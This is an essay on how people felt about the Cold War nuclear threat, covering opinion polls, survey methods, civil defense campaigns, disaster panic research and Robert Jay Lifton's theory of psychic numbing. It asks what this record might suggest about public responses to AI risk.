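# Emotional responses to the nuclear threat in the Cold War, and what they can teach about AI risk

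## The nuclear threat from 1945 to 1991 and how feelings about it were measured

During the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991, people lived with the possibility of nuclear war. Pollsters began asking Americans about the bomb right after its first use, and psychologists and psychiatrists later added questionnaires and long interviews. Together these sources form a patchy, mostly American record of how ordinary people responded to a man-made danger that could have killed most of them. The record may also help predict how people will respond to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or human extinction.

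### From Hiroshima to the end of the Soviet Union

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later another destroyed much of Nagasaki. No other country had the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In November 1952 the United States set off the first hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite the fusion of hydrogen. It was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. Long-range missiles then cut the likely warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour.

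Historians usually count the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as the closest the two sides came to nuclear war. It lasted thirteen days, but the survey researcher Tom Smith points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003) that the public experienced barely a week of it, from 22 October, when President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, to 28 October, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw them. By then, expectations of war had been rising and falling for a decade. In the polls Smith gathered, the share of Americans who expected another world war within five years was as high as 76% during the Korean War, 19% in August 1959, 53% in September 1961 and 24% in April 1963.

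That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere but underground. Détente, a general easing of relations, followed, and in 1972 it produced the first treaties limiting the American and Soviet arsenals. But *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls, reports that Americans thought relations had been getting worse since the early 1970s.

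Détente was over by the end of 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, the same month that NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe. Tension stayed high until about 1985. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at half or more, according to Gallup polls cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. That share had fallen to 29% by 1989, four years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet leadership and two years after a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but nuclear weapons remained. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the world total in 2025 at about 12,300.

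Through most of these years both governments relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Suppose Moscow considers striking American missile bases first. If enough American weapons would survive, in submarines or hardened silos, to destroy Soviet cities in reply, Moscow gains nothing from the strike, and leaders who want to live do not order it. The same reasoning restrains Washington. Deterrence therefore requires a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike, and an opponent who believes that somebody would actually give the order to use it. Both sides limited their own defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 because a country able to stop the retaliation could strike first without being destroyed. Deterrence offers little protection against an accident or a false alarm, and it rests on a threat that a government would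 have no obvious reason to carry out once its own cities were gone. Because it works by frightening the people who could start a war, a frightened citizen had no easy way to tell whether the fear was a sign that the system was failing or that it was working.

### Six states that are easy to confuse

Writers on the period use the terms fear, anxiety, worry, denial, numbing and indifference interchangeably. An invented person, Helen, helps to distinguish them. She is a bookkeeper at a lumber yard outside Pittsburgh in the autumn of 1983.

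Fear is a reaction to a danger that seems immediate. When a siren goes off at the wrong hour, Helen drops the phone and runs for her car. Ten minutes later the radio reports a fault, and her fear ends, though she is still shaking. Chronic anxiety doesn't end this way. Helen has slept badly for months, is startled by low aircraft, and could not always tell a doctor that the bomb is the reason. Worry is mostly thinking. On the drive home, she wonders whether the new missiles in Germany make war more likely and where her son would be if it came. She knows exactly what is bothering her and can usually stop thinking about it when she gets home.

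Suppose a neighbor shows Helen a map of likely targets that includes Pittsburgh. If she answers that the Russians would never dare, or that the map is propaganda, and won't hear otherwise, she is in denial, meaning she refuses to accept the threat as real or as her own. If she accepts the map but can recite the expected number of dead without emotion, she shows psychic numbing, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for a reduced capacity to feel. If she is inattentive, she hasn't thought about nuclear war since someone last brought it up. When she sees the map, she says it would be horrible and means it, looks upset for a minute, and then goes back to the ledger.

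Someone watching from across the yard would see Helen doing the accounts whether she was denying the threat, numb to it or just thinking about lumber. She would look much the same if she were worried and kept it to herself. Telling these states apart requires a closer look, and most of the evidence doesn't come from observing people closely.

Observers interpreted the average American's composure about nuclear war in opposite ways. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) compared the average American to a friend who had cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying of it. The friend understood the diagnosis, seldom worried, admitted to fear when asked and went on with her life. Some people called her brave, while others said she was suppressing her fear. The simplest explanation for the public's composure is inattention,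 and later research gives it some support. In *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans after the Cold War and found that most do not think about the possibility of a nuclear attack. But someone who was working hard to keep the subject out of mind could give the same answer.

Researchers have mostly used one label, nuclear anxiety, for any fear or worry about nuclear war that people report. Attempts to distinguish its parts date from the 1980s. Diamond and Bachman (1986), whose study of American high-school seniors Powell summarizes in a master's thesis, separated nuclear concern, or how often a person worries about nuclear war, from nuclear despair, the expectation that annihilation will come. The two produced different patterns of answers. In *Development and Validation of Anxiety Due to Nuclear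 War Threat Scale*, Ćudina, Živković and colleagues (2024) list earlier questionnaires with several subscales, including one by Newcomb that measures nuclear concern, support for nuclear weapons, fear of the future and denial, and one by Hanley and Christie that measures fear, futurelessness and powerlessness. Their own 17-item scale has a separate subscale for bodily symptoms, which brings it closer to chronic anxiety as a doctor might see it, but they tested it online on only 287 people. Denial is hard to measure with any questionnaire because people don't report that they are refusing to accept something, so researchers have to infer it.

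### Beliefs, feelings and actions

Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of adults, and sorted what they measured into beliefs, feelings and actions. Beliefs covered how likely people thought a nuclear war was, what they pictured when they imagined one, and whether they expected to survive it. Feelings covered both the emotions people reported and the nuclear policies they preferred. Actions were either political, such as writing to Congress or donating money, or aimed at survival, such as building a shelter. The three roughly agree on most issues, but on nuclear war people worried and acted far less than their bleak beliefs would suggest.

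The sorting matters because a finding under one heading is often mistaken for a finding under another. A poll in which half the public expects a war is evidence of what people believe, but it doesn't show whether they are worried. Kause and colleagues keep Fiske's headings and add a fourth, knowledge, for what people understand about the weapons and the policies, as opposed to what they suppose.

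Salience and efficacy help explain why beliefs and feelings about nuclear war so seldom turned into action. Salience is how readily and how often an issue comes to mind without prompting. Efficacy is the belief that one's own action, or that of citizens together, can change the outcome. According to Fiske, raising salience makes people's existing responses more extreme, whatever their direction. Efficacy also depends on which outcome people have in mind. In the studies she reviewed, antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one, while survivalists, who stocked shelters, thought that citizens could not prevent a war but that people could survive it. Someone who thinks a war can be neither prevented nor survived may carry on with ordinary work.

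### Four ways of asking

Estimates of how many people were afraid depend heavily on how researchers asked the question. Interviewers can ask openly what worries people, give them a list of worries to rate or rank, ask directly about nuclear war, or talk with a few people for an hour or more, as a clinician would.

The cleanest comparisons come from studies that asked the same people several questions. In 1984 Sommers and associates gave a questionnaire to more than a thousand school students in Toronto. The psychiatrist William Beardslee reviews this and similar studies in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986). The National Opinion Research Center, a survey institute in Chicago, reinterviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November 1962, as the missile crisis peaked and passed.

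| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Toronto students, 1984* | | |
| Name your three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace | Beardslee |
| Rate nine possible worries | 63% rated nuclear war very important | Beardslee |
| How often do you feel fear or anxiety about nuclear war? | 24% at least weekly, including 8% almost every day | Beardslee |
| *Illinois residents, 1962* | | |
| Were the atomic bomb or fallout on your mind last week? | 65% yes | Smith |
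| What bothered you or was on your mind most last week? | 41% mentioned Cuba | Smith |
| What do you worry about most? | 23% mentioned Cuba | Smith |
| Which events of the past six months affected you and your family most? | 7% cited the national or international political situation | Smith |

A newspaper could accurately have reported either that nearly two-thirds of Toronto's students considered nuclear war a very important worry or that one in twelve felt afraid of it on a typical day.

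An open question comes closest to measuring salience, because people have to bring up nuclear war themselves, from among all their other concerns. When Offer and colleagues asked 356 high-school juniors around Chicago about the problems facing the world, about a fifth raised nuclear issues, a category that included nuclear energy. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* reports an experiment in which answers to such questions did, on balance, reflect people's important concerns, despite a long-standing suspicion that they are merely whatever comes to mind first. The wording still matters a lot. The standard American version is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found that a new version brought out more concern about global warming, another danger that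 few people name in answer to the standard question.

When a survey includes nuclear war in a list of worries, it prompts people who might never have mentioned it. The results also depend on whether people rate or rank the items, since a student can rate everything as very worrying but has to choose when ranking. Goldenring and Doctor gave 913 Californian students a list of 20 worries in 1983, and 58% said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war, which put it third, behind a parent's death and bad grades. When the students had to choose their top five, it moved up to second. Goldenring and Doctor had deliberately placed the nuclear item among ordinary troubles. An early questionnaire by Beardslee and his colleague John Mack asked only about the nuclear issue, and Beardslee concedes that the students therefore knew what the investigators were after and may have answered accordingly.

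Direct questions share that weakness, but they are good for tracking change if the wording stays the same. American high-school seniors answered the same question every year about how often they worried about the "chance of nuclear war". In the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, the share answering "often" or "sometimes" falls from 69.4% in 1984 to 41.5% in 1991 and 21.6% in 1996. It is hard to say whether 69.4% is a lot of worry, but much safer to conclude that worry fell by two-thirds over those twelve years.

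Interviews gave the highest rate. Goodman and colleagues talked to 31 adolescents in the Boston area, and all 31 said that nuclear weapons impinged on their lives daily. Some of their statements are more powerful than anything in the surveys, but 31 volunteers from one city cannot represent a country, and people interviewed about nuclear weapons tend to say that nuclear weapons matter. Interviewers also disagree. Robert Coles, who saw young people over several sessions, concluded that deep concern was largely limited to the children of upper-class parents active in the antinuclear movement. Beardslee objects that Coles did not explain how he chose his subjects, and that the national surveys show no such class divide. Fiske wrote that nobody knew whether the clinical interviews had uncovered something about those particular people or "a deeper truth about all of us". Finding out would have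 required long interviews with a representative sample, which apparently nobody had done when she wrote.

The timing of the research also introduces bias. Fiske reports that attitude surveys multiplied after the first Soviet test, the hydrogen bomb, the Cuban missile crisis and the arms treaties, and Beardslee found that most research on young people dated from the early 1960s or from after 1980. Fewer studies cover the quieter years, so anyone who reads the studies as a continuous record will probably overestimate how frightened people were on average.

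### What a useful precedent would have to show

The argument that the public will shrug off AI risk because it shrugged off the bomb is only an analogy unless calm returned after more than one nuclear scare. Calm after one crisis may be an accident of that year, but that is harder to believe if calm returned after Korea, after Cuba and again in the late 1980s, especially if it did so in more than one country.

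It also matters what caused Helen's response, because the same poll fits three explanations. If she was numb, more facts would not have moved her. If she was inattentive, a month of news coverage might have. If she had thought it over and concluded that nothing she did would make a difference, frightening her further would have been useless or cruel unless she also had something to do.

The last condition is that the same cause is present now. A low sense of efficacy could well carry over if people feel as powerless against AI companies as they once did against two superpowers. A cause tied to the nuclear arsenals, such as the half-hour warning of a missile attack, could carry over only if AI has a close equivalent.

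Parts of the nuclear record may fail this demanding test on the question of cause alone. Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 search results for research since the Cold War, kept 256 articles, and found only some evidence that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies. In an announcement by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), the researchers call for retesting even well-established findings before drawing conclusions about how people respond to nuclear weapons today. Applying those findings to a different technology such as AI requires at least as much care.

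## Civil defense and the official management of fear

American officials had little evidence of how the public would react to a nuclear attack, but many expected panic. They designed civil defense programs of drills, shelters, evacuation and instruction partly around that expectation. The programs' official purpose was to protect civilians in an attack, but in the 1950s officials also used them to shape how people felt beforehand.

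In *The Imaginary War* (1994), Guy Oakes argues that this second purpose was the real one. He had explained why in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (1993). Deterrence had to convince the Soviet government, but it also required Americans to live with the risk of nuclear war for years. Oakes thinks they would do so only if they believed that such a war would be bearable. Otherwise their resolve might fail in a crisis.

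Planners therefore wanted people to be afraid, but only to a degree. *Exposed to Nuclear Energy*, Strejan-Hamblen's article on children's books of the 1950s, summarizes Oakes's distinction between nuclear fear, which would get people to volunteer and train, and nuclear terror, which would make them hysterical or so helpless that they gave up. Emotion management is Oakes's term for the effort to produce fear without terror. In a passage quoted in *The Feeling American*, he defines it as a strategy for "the mobilization, administration, and control of emotional life". But the same facts can produce both states, since a warning vivid enough to make a family stock its cellar may also persuade them that the cellar is pointless.

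### Teaching people to cope

President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War. The agency first requested $403 million, including $250 million for shelters, and Congress approved $31.75 million. Blanchard (1985), a federal civil defense planner, blames both sides for the shortfall in the history *American Civil Defense 1945–1984*. Key congressmen thought protection was a job for states, towns and citizens, and told the agency to stick to training and guidance. FCDA officials could not say how many lives the $250 million would save, and then asked for the same sum in each of the next two years.

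These budgets do not fully fit Oakes's account, because an agency that wanted only to make people feel safe would probably not have asked for so many shelters three years in a row. The FCDA concentrated on instruction partly because that was what it could afford.

Civil defense officials took their method for managing fear from Project East River, a study that a research organization sponsored by several universities carried out for the government in 1951 and 1952. They came to treat its report as their bible. The researchers admitted that the prospect of a Soviet attack was so staggering that people felt nothing could be done. They proposed dividing the problem into what came before, during and after an attack, and then dividing it further until each piece was a job that somebody could learn, such as putting out a fire in an attic. Planners hoped to recruit fifteen million volunteers as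 wardens, firefighters, rescuers, cooks and auxiliary police. According to Oakes, the police volunteers would have had to arrest or shoot survivors who panicked, looted or rioted.

The FCDA began a publicity campaign called Alert America in June 1951 to find these volunteers. The campaign combined reassurance with a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behavior by frightening its audience. Three convoys of trucks carried models, films and photographs of an atomic attack around the country, and the advertisements promised to show visitors how to "beat the bomb". About 1.1 million people in some seventy cities saw the exhibits during nine months of 1952, which was less than a tenth of the number of volunteers the FCDA wanted.

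Children had less choice about taking part. Schools drilled most pupils in the elementary and middle grades to get under their desks and cover their heads. The film *Duck and Cover*, from the early 1950s, taught the same routine with a cartoon turtle named Bert, who withdrew into his shell at the first sign of danger. Children were meant to be alert but cheerful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* describes a soothing companion comic book from 1953, "Andy's Atomic Adventure", with a boy, his dog and a mushroom cloud on the cover. Some children also wore identity tags, which Strejan-Hamblen says the authorities could have used to identify their bodies. Pupils mostly did as their teachers asked, but it is harder to know how they felt, because most research on children's nuclear fears came later.

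Val Peterson, who ran the FCDA under President Eisenhower, gave adults a sterner lesson in "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?", published in *Collier's* on 21 August 1953. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?* reprints long passages from the article. Peterson claimed that 90% of all emergency measures after an atomic blast would depend on preventing panic in the first 90 seconds, although no American city had experienced such a blast. He imagined that a rumor of safety would draw crowds to the tip of Manhattan, where they would push thousands of people into the harbor. Readers could test themselves by counting crosses on the page while an alarm clock rang, or by rating how they felt when the doorbell and the telephone rang at once, from "I'm not bothered" to "I blow up". Peterson's remedies were sensible enough: a battery radio, three days of food and water, a home shelter,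 and some knowledge of enemy weapons.

Officials meant civil defense to calm the public. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), counts their heavy emphasis on it among the things that increased nuclear anxiety in the 1950s.

### Rehearsing the war

From 1954 the FCDA rehearsed for nuclear war every year in an exercise called Operation Alert. The first tested only civil defense organizations, but the second, from 15 to 17 June 1955, involved much of the country. Planners picked fifty cities for imaginary destruction, added seven more as a surprise, and estimated 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. Eisenhower, his Cabinet and some 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 undisclosed sites. The White House kept reporters in an office building in Richmond, Virginia, and supplied them with pictures and announcements. Broadcasting executives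 were happy to help and suggested that live coverage of the president at work would be "most reassuring to the American people".

The 1956 exercise lasted a week. In Canton, Ohio, Boy Scouts, Girl Scouts and members of a Jewish service organization played the patients while a hospital moved to a field site twenty miles away, and the local civil defense director could hardly believe how smoothly it went. At Wright City, Missouri, women's clubs served stew to families who were pretending to have fled St. Louis. Some cities held their own drills, such as an evacuation of downtown Spokane in April 1954 that involved about 11,000 people. By taking part, people could come to see a catastrophe as a list of chores, as Project East River had recommended.

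Others refused to take shelter. During the 1955 drill, the Catholic pacifist Dorothy Day and a small group of others stayed in City Hall Park in New York when the sirens sounded, and police arrested them. They objected to the drill because it taught people to accept nuclear war. By 1960 hundreds of people were refusing in the same park, including mothers with their children. Many other New Yorkers neither protested nor took the exercise seriously. Meisler (1960), in *Charade of Civil Defense*, reports that the authorities had approved the Men's Bar at the Waldorf-Astoria as a shelter, so a hundred men kept drinking there during a simulated attack by three bombs. At Yankee Stadium the people in the cheap seats went under the stands, while those in the grandstand stayed put.

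Eisenhower had stopped believing in the exercise as well. On 17 June 1955, the last day of that year's drill, he told his Cabinet that "all the ordinary processes by which we run this country will simply not work". He expected soup kitchens, millions of homeless people and something close to a national military camp. The following January, he wrote in his diary that the size of the Soviet stockpile limited the damage in a hypothetical war more than anything his own government had arranged did. The FCDA meanwhile kept telling Americans that they could survive an attack and resume their lives.

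Oakes calls this a deception for reasons of state, and the minutes he quotes support part of the charge. They show that Eisenhower thought the promise of a return to normal life was false. But in the same meeting he talked about how to "mobilize what is left of 165 million people", which suggests that he expected some people to survive. Whether civil defense could have saved lives is a separate question from whether it could have saved the American way of life, and the official publicity conflated the two.

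### Would people have panicked?

The planners started with some evidence about panic, and it did not support their premise. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's study of the air war, found that German civilians lost faith in their leaders under bombing but kept working efficiently for as long as they had the means. Crowds fled Hiroshima on the day of the attack, but thousands of people were returning the next day to look for relatives. Yet at a 1950 conference on the psychology of disasters, Frank Fremont-Smith, one of the invited experts, called the country "relatively ripe for a panic reaction". Ghamari-Tabrizi's *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War* follows what the participants did next.

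The Army Chemical Corps wanted to know how civilians would behave under attack. It could not test this directly, so it paid for studies of peacetime disasters. The National Opinion Research Center, which later interviewed people in Illinois during the Cuban missile crisis, drew up a plan that listed "the reduction and control of panic reactions" first among the things disaster managers had to achieve. Its teams produced eight field studies, the largest on a tornado in Arkansas.

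The field that grew out of the army-funded research on how to control panic found little panic. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the center's original field researchers, went on to found the Disaster Research Center, a university institute whose staff have studied more than 500 events. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, they found that panic was of very little practical importance, and that when it did occur, it was brief, involved few people and did not spread. Mawson (2005) reviews research on combat, air raids, fires and natural disasters and similarly concludes that mass panic is uncommon and that people more often help one another.

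Some of the disagreement is about what "panic" means. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes a construction worker who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 and described the stairwell as "a mass panic". People in a disaster are usually terrified, and it is natural to call that panic. Researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean roughly a fear that makes people flee without regard for sense or for one another. By that definition, someone who is very frightened but still walks down the stairs behind a stranger is not panicking.

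A tornado is also a poor model of a nuclear war. Ghamari-Tabrizi calls the comparison the "Grand Analogy", and the researchers knew its weaknesses. In a memorandum on shelters they pointed out that tornado victims can run, dig and rescue people, whereas a family sheltering from fallout would have to sit still for two weeks, hiding from something invisible that threatened the whole of society. An analogy this weak can't show whether people would panic. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists the conditions that usually have to coincide for panic to occur: people believe that they are about to be trapped, see the exits closing, think that flight is the only way to live, and have nobody to help them. The Manhattan that Peterson described, with its bridges and tunnels jammed, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. He had reason to worry about places like that, but very little reason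 to treat panic as the likely response of a nation, and the bombed cities, which are the nearest real cases, are evidence against that view.

The belief that people panic in disasters has nevertheless lasted. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) describes its revival after the attacks of September 2001, even though people's behavior at the World Trade Center had contradicted it. The article looks for the reason in the interests of institutions, since a public that seems about to panic also seems to need someone to take command.

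*One Nation Underground* reports that by 1960 a large majority of Americans had not even thought about preparing for a nuclear war. Nuclear terror had not necessarily made them give up in despair. Many people thought that civil defense was the government's job, even though the government was telling them that it was their own responsibility.

### What cover and shelter can do

The advice in *Duck and Cover* makes more sense a few miles from an explosion than directly beneath one, where it looks absurd. Light from the explosion arrives at once, while the blast travels only a little faster than sound, so a child three miles from a bomb of the Hiroshima type would have had around ten seconds between the flash and the flying glass. A desk gives useful protection against glass and falling plaster, but none against a hydrogen bomb that flattens the school.

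Shelters work mainly against fallout, the radioactive dust that a ground-level explosion throws up and the wind carries away. An American test in March 1954 showed that lethal fallout could cover thousands of square miles, so people far from any target were also in danger. These were also the people a shelter could help. Fallout's radiation weakens quickly at first, dropping to about a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. Someone who stays behind enough earth or concrete for those two weeks avoids most of the dose.

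In 1957 a committee that Eisenhower had appointed recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, which it estimated would prevent nearly half of the casualties in a war. Eisenhower turned the plan down, mostly because of its cost and because he was trying to ease relations with Moscow. Blanchard writes that every government study published in the period he covers found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. He worked for the agency responsible, and the estimates were never tested because the war never happened. But the argument for shelters depends only on there being some people whom the blast would spare and the fallout would kill, and a limited attack would have left a great many people in that position.

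Oakes has an objection that would apply even to a well-funded program. He points out that civil defense assumes working roads, power stations and water mains, and people willing to turn up for their shifts. An official pamphlet advised survivors to wash off radioactive dust in the shower, which assumed that somebody would still be running the waterworks. Oakes concludes that civil defense is impossible wherever it is necessary, because a society that functions well enough to carry out the plans does not need them.

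Oakes's objection is too simple, because an attack can ruin one part of a country and leave another functioning. Wright City is 44 miles from St. Louis, and if its houses and stoves are intact, it can help refugees from St. Louis who need it. The objection is much stronger against an attack on the scale the superpowers could mount by the 1980s, which might have left too few such towns to make a difference.

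### The shelter scare of 1961

President Kennedy tried to be honest about the limits of civil defense. On 25 May 1961 he told Congress that it was not cheap, could not guarantee protection against blast and could not deter an attack. He called it insurance against a war that began through accident, miscalculation or irrationality. He promised less than the FCDA had, and gave people a reason to prepare without telling them that they would be fine.

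The address people remembered was the one Kennedy gave on television two months later, on 25 July. The Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and he spoke about the danger of war and urged families to think about shelter. The columnist James Reston, quoted in American Heritage, wrote that the president had scared "the daylights out of people". Time's *Civil Defense* reported that requests for pamphlets were swamping civil defense offices and that thousands of Americans had started digging shelters. Shelters were going up near missile bases, and in towns such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, where many residents had worked on the bomb. But thousands of people were a small share of a country of more than 180 million, and not everybody wanted to survive a nuclear war. A bank clerk in Denver told Time that she would "just as soon be killed" as come out to a desolated country.

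Kennedy had left it unclear what each household should do, and people began arguing about whether they could turn their neighbors away. L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, wrote that a family could justly use force to keep others out of its shelter, and other clergymen were appalled. The argument took place in magazines, but it resembled the social breakdown that civil defense planners had spent a decade trying to prevent. It disturbed Kennedy, who shifted the program from backyard shelters toward public ones and afterward gave it little publicity.

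Congress for once provided the full $207.6 million, and officials began marking and stocking shelter space in existing buildings. By the time Kennedy died, they had found space for 110 million people but stocked enough for only 14 million. According to Blanchard, public interest had fallen almost to its earlier level by the start of 1962. That year Congress cut the program's funding to about half of what it had just granted. During the Cuban missile crisis in October, people again asked their local officials where to take shelter. Interest then faded again, and in 1964 a Senate subcommittee shelved the bill to fund new shelters.

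This sequence gives little support to the idea that training could keep fear steady and moderate. Public interest in shelters rose and fell with how close war seemed. Officials could add to the alarm, as Kennedy did, but they could not sustain it when war seemed less likely.

### Crisis relocation, shovels and whitewash

In the 1970s planners returned to evacuation, which was much cheaper than building shelters. Under crisis relocation, which the Defense Department began to develop in 1975, people in likely target areas would leave for safer "host" communities during the days of tension before an attack. Suppose the order reaches Helen, the bookkeeper outside Pittsburgh. She collects her son, fills the car if the station still has petrol, and joins the traffic to a small town whose school gymnasium has space for them. The plan works only if the government recognizes the crisis early enough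 to empty its cities before anybody fires, and is willing to do so while the Soviet leadership is watching.

The Reagan administration wanted $252 million for civil defense in fiscal year 1983 as the start of a seven-year program costing about $4.2 billion. Opponents said the program was part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war and would help bring one about. Congress granted $147.8 million, and the House Appropriations Committee, which still favored more civil defense in principle, said it did not believe the relocation plan would work. The next year the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the FCDA's eventual successor, presented a new approach that also covered hurricanes, tornadoes and chemical accidents, but the two House subcommittee chairmen thought the agency had mostly changed the wording.

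T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, did the program more harm than any committee. He told the reporter Robert Scheer that people could dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and put three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. This was reasonable advice about fallout, since three feet of packed earth blocks nearly all of the radiation, but it was a grotesque description of a war between the superpowers. It left out the blast, the fires and how survivors would find food. Scheer called his book *With Enough Shovels*, and the phrase became associated with the administration just as the freeze, the campaign to halt the nuclear arms race, was gaining support.

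The British government had a similar experience with *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that went on public sale in 1980. It told householders to whitewash their windows against the heat flash, lean doors against an inside wall, pile bags of earth on them, and live underneath with enough food and water for fourteen days. It also explained what to do if someone died in the shelter. Officials had originally planned to distribute it only when war looked close, when people would have welcomed something practical to do. Instead, the public read it in peacetime and had time to question whether such a shelter would protect them. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and disarmament campaigners cited the official advice as proof that no real protection existed.

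Officials in the 1950s assumed that people would support deterrence if they thought a nuclear war would be bearable. By the early 1980s, when an official described such a war as bearable, many people took it as a sign that he might be willing to fight one.

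## Lifton's idea of psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton, the psychiatrist who described psychic numbing, thought Americans felt too little about nuclear war, while civil defense planners worried that they would feel too much. He based his explanation on a reaction he had found in survivors of an atomic bomb. The main dispute is whether people who have only heard about the bomb react the same way.

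### The Hiroshima interviews

In April 1962 Lifton was in Japan to study young people when he and his wife, Betty Jean Lifton, visited Hiroshima. The photographs in its museum left them almost physically ill. *Nuclear Minds* (Zwigenberg, 2023), a history of psychological research on the two atomic bombings, describes Lifton's meeting there with Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist who had been studying the survivors. Lifton found the conversation unsatisfying, but he recorded Kubo's observations. The disaster had no clear end for survivors, because they feared they could still fall sick and die from it. They seemed reasonably calm, even when discussing bomb tests, but certain reminders caused them great anxiety.

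Lifton decided to stay in Hiroshima, where, by his own account in *Partisan Review* (1970), he worked for six months and interviewed 75 survivors. He chose about half at random from an official list, and the other half because they had been active for years on problems connected with the bomb. His first report, *Psychological Effects of the Atomic Bomb in Hiroshima*, appeared in 1963, and his book *Death in Life* in 1967.

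The random half is important because a study of activists alone would have shown little about ordinary survivors. But Lifton asked people to remember a day seventeen years earlier, and his sample included nobody from a city that had escaped bombing. The interviews are good evidence that some survivors stopped feeling, but weaker evidence of how common this was or how much of the survivors' later unhappiness it caused. Lifton called his approach partly speculative.

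### How closing off works

Lifton called the survivors' first reaction psychic closing-off. They could see and understand what was happening around them, but they no longer felt it.

Suppose a man walking out of Hiroshima passes burned people who beg him for water. He can help one or two at most, and if he felt the usual pity and horror for each of them, he might not be able to go on walking. His feelings shut down. In a passage that Alvarez (1970) quotes, Lifton describes two ways in which this protects him. One is a kind of unspoken reasoning: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place." The man also feels less at the mercy of what surrounds him. For a time the scene becomes less real to him, which keeps him from losing his grip on reality altogether. Lifton called this numbing a "reversible form of symbolic death".

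Denial is therefore only a small part of the process. The man doesn't dispute that there was an explosion or that people are dying, but he refuses, without putting it into words, to let the deaths feel fully real to him.

The process becomes harmful if it does not reverse. A man who still cannot feel the horror years later may be unable to mourn or to fit the event into the rest of his life. Lifton's broader term, psychic numbing, covers this lasting condition. In *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), a conversation published in the journal *Daedalus*, he described trauma as a state in which anxiety alternates with numbing. This description fits the calm but easily alarmed people Kubo had met. Lifton took what he had learned in Hiroshima, and later from Vietnam veterans, to the committee that drafted the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, which entered the American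 psychiatric manual in 1980.

A reviewer of *Death in Life* in The New York Review of Books in March 1968 thought Lifton had overrated the survivors' guilt and psychological defenses. The reviewer saw people so astonished that they were no longer sure they had a world at all, and pointed out that they showed little hatred and almost none had killed themselves. Lifton himself did not think all survivors stayed numb. Writing for the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2009), he recalled raw pain in 1962 but also considerable resilience among people who had reclaimed their lives.

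### From survivors to everyone else

Lifton began to extend the idea in *Death in Life*, partly because of his own experience interviewing survivors. The first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, and he got through the later ones by concentrating on the research. He called this selective numbing. If listening to survivors could make numbing necessary, people could go numb without having been in Hiroshima in August 1945. People who heard him lecture on the bombing sometimes told him they had resented the next speakers for talking about more ordinary matters. Lifton thought the lecture had briefly freed them from a "universal psychic numbing".

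He developed the argument in *The Broken Connection* (1979), in the article *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982) and in Lifton and Falk (1982), *Indefensible Weapons*, which he wrote with the international lawyer Richard Falk. Its main premises are these:

1. People shut off their feelings when they face images of death that they can neither respond to nor make sense of.
2. Photographs, reports and imagination can supply such images, so people don't have to be present at a disaster.
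3. Since Hiroshima, and especially since the hydrogen bomb, everyone has carried some image of human extinction.
4. This image is harder to bear than the thought of one's own death. People come to terms with dying partly by expecting something to outlast them, such as their children, their work, their religion or the natural world. Lifton called this symbolic immortality, and a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry it on.
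5. People who have never experienced a nuclear attack therefore numb themselves to the possibility of one, and this explains much of their calm.

Lifton concluded that people who feel nothing about the weapons will not oppose them, and that numbing therefore helps the danger persist. *Beyond psychic numbing* ends by describing a hopeful growth in public awareness, which was strengthening the antinuclear movement. Activists made considerable use of the idea of psychic numbing.

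The Hiroshima interviews support the first premise. Lifton's own reaction gives some support to the second, but he had spent months listening to survivors describe the bombing. Helen, the bookkeeper outside Pittsburgh, has only seen a mushroom cloud on television, which may not be enough to trigger a defense strong enough to get someone through Hiroshima.

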